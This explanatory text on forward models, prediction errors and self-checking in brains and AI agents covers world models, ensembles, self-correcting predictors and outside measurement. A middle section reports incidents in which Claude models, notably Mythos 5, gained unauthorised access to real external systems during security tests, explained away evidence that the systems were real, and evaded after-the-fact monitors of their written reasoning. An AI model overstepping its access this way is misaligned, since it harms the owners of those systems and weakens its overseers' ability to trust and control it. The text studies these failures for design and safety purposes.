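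Some designs deliberately use the same parts to choose an action and to predict its result. In the molecule-designing agent described earlier, one language model produces both the candidate and the prediction from a single internal state. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage because training the prediction also improves the features that the agent uses to choose. But because the state is shared, a false belief about chemistry can make a bad molecule look good and also make its predicted score high. The agent discovers the error because a separate program measures the molecule, and it would not if it judged its own results.

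A world model used to train a policy cannot also certify it, because the check would repeat the model's errors. Suppose a world model rates 100 plans that would all really score 50, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The plan with the highest rating will get about 62.5 on average, because it is the plan the model overrates most. If the same model then checks that plan, it will give the same rating. Training a policy on a world model's predictions is a similar search over far more than 100 plans. Wang and colleagues add that the finished policy can keep the model's biases even if it never uses the model again.

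A second world model helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the second model would rate the chosen plan at 50 on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, it would give about 56, which is still too high. The second model takes about as much compute to train and run as the first, and its errors may not be very independent if engineers train both on the same data. A different kind of sensor can help more. For example, a microphone would register the breaking glass even if every camera-based model missed it. The nodulus and uvula have a similar role in the brain if, as the neural recordings suggest, they estimate the head's motion without using the motor command.

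### Evidence explained away

An agent can also notice a conflict with its expectations and find a reason to disregard it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth, the model met considerable evidence that the systems were real but mostly interpreted it as part of the simulation.

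These models had an expectation and observations that conflicted with it, though they did not compute a numerical residual. One of them spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the original, so hardly any test could count against this idea. Similarly, a forward model flexible enough to fit every outcome never produces a residual. The AI model eventually recognised that the systems were real and stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued.

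Anthropic was most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. When the company showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task biased its reading.

This suggests a fairly easy check, in which a fresh copy of the agent judges the evidence without seeing the agent's account of it. The copy has the same training, so it would probably repeat any mistake that training caused. It may also misjudge evidence that makes sense only in context.

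A monitor that reads the agent's account can repeat the agent's error. Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. Newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

However, recognising the conflict might not have been enough. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness and treats it as a separate fault from biased reasoning. The second premise of the argument from posture fails here, because the agent noticed a discrepancy but did not correct its behaviour.

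The assessment also corrected an earlier one from July, in which Anthropic had reported that the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. An agent's written expectation may not match the expectation that governs its actions, so a comparator that used only the written one could be checking the wrong prediction.

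### Is the model wrong, or has the world changed?

As the leaning example showed, even an accurate residual doesn't identify its cause, and the cause determines which other movements need correcting. If a reach with the left hand ends 4 centimetres short because the arm is tired, that arm will fall short in other reaches too, but the right arm will not. If something outside held the left arm back, it might hold back the right arm too, or it might be gone by the next reach.

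Berniker and Kording (2008), in *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization*, proposed that the nervous system estimates where an error came from, and that this estimate determines which other movements change. If the nervous system attributes the error to the limb, the correction applies wherever that limb reaches but not to the other limb. Their model reproduced many of the patterns that earlier experiments had found in how people carry a correction from one movement to another.

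The estimate depends partly on what the nervous system expected beforehand. *A Bayesian Model of Sensory Adaptation* explains that Berniker and Kording's model divides the error according to how probable an outside disturbance is, while its own model divides it according to variances. In a simple version of the variance method, each cause gets a share of the error in proportion to its variance. Suppose changes in the arm have a variance of 1 and outside disturbances a variance of 3. Ignoring sensor noise, the best guess attributes 1 centimetre of a 4-centimetre shortfall to the arm and 3 to the outside world. If the variances were swapped, it would attribute 3 centimetres to the arm and 1 to the outside world for the same observed error.

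An artificial agent also has to decide how much of a prediction error comes from its own model and how much from the world. If its designers assume that the world is unpredictable and the model nearly perfect, the agent will attribute the model's errors to the world and seldom update. If they assume the opposite, it will revise its model of its body after every bump.

### Forward models that compete

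Another way to identify the cause is to keep several forward models, each suited to different conditions, and compare their errors. Wolpert and Kawato (1998) proposed in *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control* that the brain does this. They paired each forward model with an inverse model, which computes the command that should produce a desired movement.

One example is lifting a drinks can that may be full or empty. If the lift goes wrong, the difference between the desired and actual movement shows that the current controller is unsuitable, but not which other controller would be better, because the others haven't been tried. But every forward model can receive a copy of the same command and predict its result, so a single movement can test all the forward models.

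Each pair gets a share of the control, which Wolpert and Kawato call its responsibility:

responsibility of pair i = exp(−eᵢ² / σ²) / (sum of exp(−eⱼ² / σ²) over all pairs),

where e is a forward model's prediction error and σ sets how sharply the shares favour the best one. Suppose the full-can model predicts that the hand will rise 2 centimetres in the first moments of the lift, the empty-can model predicts 6, and the hand rises 5. The errors are 3 and 1. If σ² is 4, the full-can pair gets a responsibility of 0.12 and the empty-can pair 0.88. The empty-can controller then supplies most of the command and does most of the learning, which protects what the other pair has learned about full cans.

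Sensory cues, such as a can looking full, can also set the responsibilities before the movement. A misleading cue would select the wrong pair until feedback arrived, which may partly explain what happens when people step onto a stopped escalator.

Wolpert and Kawato cite several findings that suggest people keep separate models. People may need hours to adapt to a distortion but often lose the adaptation quickly when the distortion ends, sometimes as soon as they leave the equipment. They also adapt faster each time the same distortion returns. Both findings would be surprising if people had only one model and had to overwrite it every time. *Multiple Paired Forward-Inverse Models for Human Motor Learning and Control* (Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato, 1998) reports simulations in which the system learned to handle several objects and choose between them.

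The shares always add up to 1, even when every model is wrong. If somebody knocks the arm and the hand rises 20 centimetres, the errors are 18 and 14, and the empty-can pair gets almost all the responsibility. An agent that uses this method must therefore also check whether the smallest error is small enough for that model to be credible. The method also requires training and running a forward model for each condition the agent is meant to recognise.

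### Choosing an action as a test

Competing models are useful only when they predict different results. Suppose a robot's joint turns 6 degrees when commanded to turn 10. A slipping belt might lose 40% of every movement, or a heavy load might take 4 degrees off each one. Both explanations predict 6 degrees, so the residual can't separate them. A command of 20 degrees would, because the joint would turn 12 degrees with the slipping belt and 16 with the heavy load.

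Test actions can also reveal faults that ordinary work never exposes. An agent's records cover the actions it preferred and contain little about the alternatives, so a forward model could have an excellent record and still be badly wrong about actions the agent never chooses. For this reason, *RSI-Anything* (2026), which describes a way for agents to improve themselves with world models, limits its conclusions to the range of candidates that the feedback covers.

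The work that introduced the training penalty also used its search to choose tests. The experiment began with models trained on only 5% of the usual data for Reacher and the cube task. Twice during training, alternatives that the model had wrongly preferred were carried out, and the real outcomes were added to the data. Each round added 10% of the initial amount. A comparison group got the same number of extra examples from the same starting points, but with the action changed in random directions. The models planned better after the chosen tests than after the random ones.

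In the earlier joint example, the chosen test would be the 12.5-degree command. The model predicts a turn of 10 degrees but the joint turns 12.5, which shows that the model underestimates the effect of its commands.

These tests needed a simulator that could return to the exact moment of an earlier decision. A physical robot can only try to recreate that moment, and each test takes time and causes wear. The most informative action may also be dangerous. A robot can't safely drop many glasses to test its model of how they fall, and a software agent can't safely make payments from a bank account just to see what happens.

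### Doing nothing as a baseline

An agent that sometimes does nothing can also learn how the world changes without its action. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, trained a network to predict the total change in an observation after any action, including no action. For a given observation, the prediction for no action is the change caused by the world. Subtracting it from the prediction for a real action gives the change caused by the agent. If the network predicts that the scene will shift 7 degrees when the agent turns and 2 degrees when it doesn't, the turn accounts for 5 degrees.

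Here the network also predicts changes that come from outside, so any remaining error counts as the model's own error, and training reduces it. The usual comparator instead attributes whatever the forward model failed to predict to outside causes.

Wilkins and Stathis describe an earlier walking robot that learned a forward model on flat ground and successfully used the residual to keep its balance on slopes. However, its model treated gravity as an effect of the robot's own actions, so they argue that it would fall over on Mars. Their own method separated the effects of gravity from those of the agent's pushes in a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. In a video game, it separated the movement of a chicken that the agent controlled from the movement of passing cars.

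Another simulation copied the turntable experiments on monkeys by placing an agent on a rotating platform. In one case, the agent and the platform turned in opposite directions and the view hardly changed, yet the network recovered both rotations. The leaning example involved a similar cancellation, in which a push hid a person's weak muscles. But the colour of the simulated platform showed which way it was about to turn, whereas an unexpected push gives no such sign.

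The method assumes the world would change the same way whatever the agent did. That is reasonable for cars on a fixed path, but less so for a driver who brakes when the chicken steps out. Wilkins and Stathis also tested only the next observation and left effects that build up over several steps for later work.

How difficult it is to collect the baseline depends on the task. A chicken at the side of a road can wait safely, but a standing robot falls over if it switches off its motors. The robot's designers would have to use something like "hold the present posture" as the baseline. Holding a posture is itself an action, and its effects would count as part of the world.

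### Ensembles and stated uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting points. Their predictions should be similar where the training data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. An agent can use this disagreement as a warning before it acts.

Suppose five models predict how far a box will slide. On a familiar floor they give 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 10.2 centimetres, with a spread of about 0.16. On ice, which was not in their training data, they give 6, 15, 11, 19 and 9, with a spread of about 5. An agent should trust the first set more and might test the ice with a gentle push.

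A model can also learn to output a variance with each prediction. Wang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from randomness in the environment from uncertainty about the model itself. In an ensemble, the average of the output variances estimates the uncertainty from randomness, and the variance among the predictions estimates the uncertainty about the model. If each model outputs a variance of 4 on ice, where the variance among the predictions is 26, the total is about 4 + 26 = 30. More data should reduce the variance among the predictions but not the variance that comes from randomness.

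*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes how an early system called PETS built uncertainty about its model's predictions into its planning. Other systems limit the damage from a wrong model by predicting only a few steps ahead, or by training the agent to be cautious about outcomes that its data don't support well. The first approach limits how far ahead the agent can plan, and the second can lead it to reject a good plan because the plan is unfamiliar.

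Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that a prediction is right than disagreement is that it's wrong. If a worn wheel shortened every slide in the training data, all five models would learn the same error and make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Five full models also take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. Sharing an encoder saves much of that compute, but all five models then lack any information the encoder fails to capture.

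Designers can check a model's stated uncertainty by counting how often outcomes fall within its predicted ranges. If ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contain only 70%, they are too narrow. If the errors follow a bell curve, widening the ranges by about 59% would correct the overall rate. The ranges could still be too wide for easy movements and too narrow for rare, dangerous ones, so designers need to count separately for different conditions. That takes many recorded outcomes, and the rarest conditions provide the fewest. The September 2026 survey still lists calibrated uncertainty among the field's open problems.

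### Predictors that correct themselves

A robot can measure its model's error after every action and use it to correct the next prediction without retraining. An, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this for a world model with fixed weights in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*. After each action, the system adds the error remaining in the corrected prediction to a running total, then adds a fraction of that total to the next prediction.

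When robots started from unfamiliar positions, the correction reduced prediction error by 73% on one simulated task and by 65% and 76% on two tasks with a real arm. It helped less when the cause of the error kept changing. Across four simulated tasks, it reduced error by 48% under altered lighting but only 7% under sensor noise, which has no lasting pattern to learn.

An and colleagues used the corrected predictions to steer a policy towards states that resembled expert demonstrations. The full system also gave more weight to the features that the robot's actions affect. With unfamiliar starting positions, it raised the success rate from 40% to 80% at picking up a peach and from 20% to 70% at opening a drawer. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

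Three simulated tasks separate the benefit of the correction from that of the steering:

| Task | Policy alone | Steering, uncorrected model | Steering, corrected model | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 36% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Tool-Hang | 27% | 22% | 32% | 36% |
| Transport | 34% | 46% | 54% | 60% |

On Tool-Hang, steering with the uncorrected model made the robot worse, and correcting the model reversed this. On Square, the correction alone made no difference to success, although it greatly reduced the prediction error. The correction takes little computing time, but steering slows every decision because the system has to run the world model repeatedly to choose an action.

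### How an update can hide a fault

The same correction can hide a fault. An and colleagues prove that if the model's error settles at a constant value, the error of the corrected prediction shrinks to zero. This guarantees accuracy, but the constant error may come from a part that is wearing out, and an alarm based on the corrected prediction's error may then fail to go off.

Take the joint with the slipping belt, which turns 6 degrees when the model predicts 10. Let d be the uncorrected error, −4 degrees, and e the stored discrepancy, which starts at zero. The system adds g × e to each prediction, where g is the gain, and then updates e by the rule

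next e = (1 − g) × e + d.

The residual that remains is d − g × e. With a gain of 0.5 and the same noise and alarm threshold as in the leaning example, the alarm soon falls silent:

| Cycle | Correction added to the prediction | Average residual | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | −4° | 60% |
| 2 | −2° | −2° | 12% |
| 3 | −3° | −1° | 3% |
| 4 | −3.5° | −0.5° | 1.5% |
| Much later | −4° | 0° | 1% |

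The belt is still slipping. The model now predicts the slip correctly, so the robot can plan for it by commanding a larger turn to reach the same angle. But nobody gets a warning before the belt breaks. If the belt wears slowly, even the first alarm may never come, as with the slowly drifting sensor in the leaning example.

People can absorb a lasting distortion in the same way, as Izawa and Shadmehr found with the rotated cursor.

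The robot's correction still contains a record of the fault. In the example, the stored discrepancy settles at −8 degrees and the correction at −4. Engineers can therefore set a second alarm on the size of the correction. They can also keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its predictions with the observations, which would still give a residual of −4 degrees. Either check will also flag harmless lasting changes, such as a new tool in the gripper, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the change as normal.

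Updating a model also makes its track record harder to interpret, because a long record of good predictions could hide a recent update that made the model worse. *RSI-Anything* therefore links each prediction to the model version that made it. Predictions from earlier versions remain available for studying past decisions but don't count towards the current error estimate. The drawback is that each new version starts with little evidence about its accuracy. A conformal threshold like CheckVLA's would also need new calibration runs.

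### Measuring outcomes from outside

The remaining remedy is to measure some results without using the agent's predictor, encoder or own account of events. The tests of the training penalty depended on this. The researchers measured physical distances directly in the simulator, in millimetres for the cube and radians for the arm, so they could tell that an action with a lower model error had led to a worse result.

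Outside the simulator, such measurements take time or money. A warehouse might weigh a sample of finished boxes, and a company might have a person inspect some of an agent's completed tasks. Li and colleagues limited how many measurements their molecule-designing agent could use because they are often expensive.

The number of checks needed depends on how rare the fault is. If it spoils 5% of jobs, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad job. If it spoils 1%, the same chance takes a sample of 299. Random selection matters because an agent that chose which jobs to submit, or flagged only the ones that surprised it, would leave out the failures it had expected.

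Periodic checks are too slow to catch a slip or a fall, but they can show that the faster comparator has become unreliable. Engineers can then recalibrate the model or withdraw the agent. The outside instrument also needs checking, as a pilot's attitude indicator does.

Outside checks also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one. In a re-creation of such a situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far those figures apply to the real world, because the re-creation is itself a simulation.
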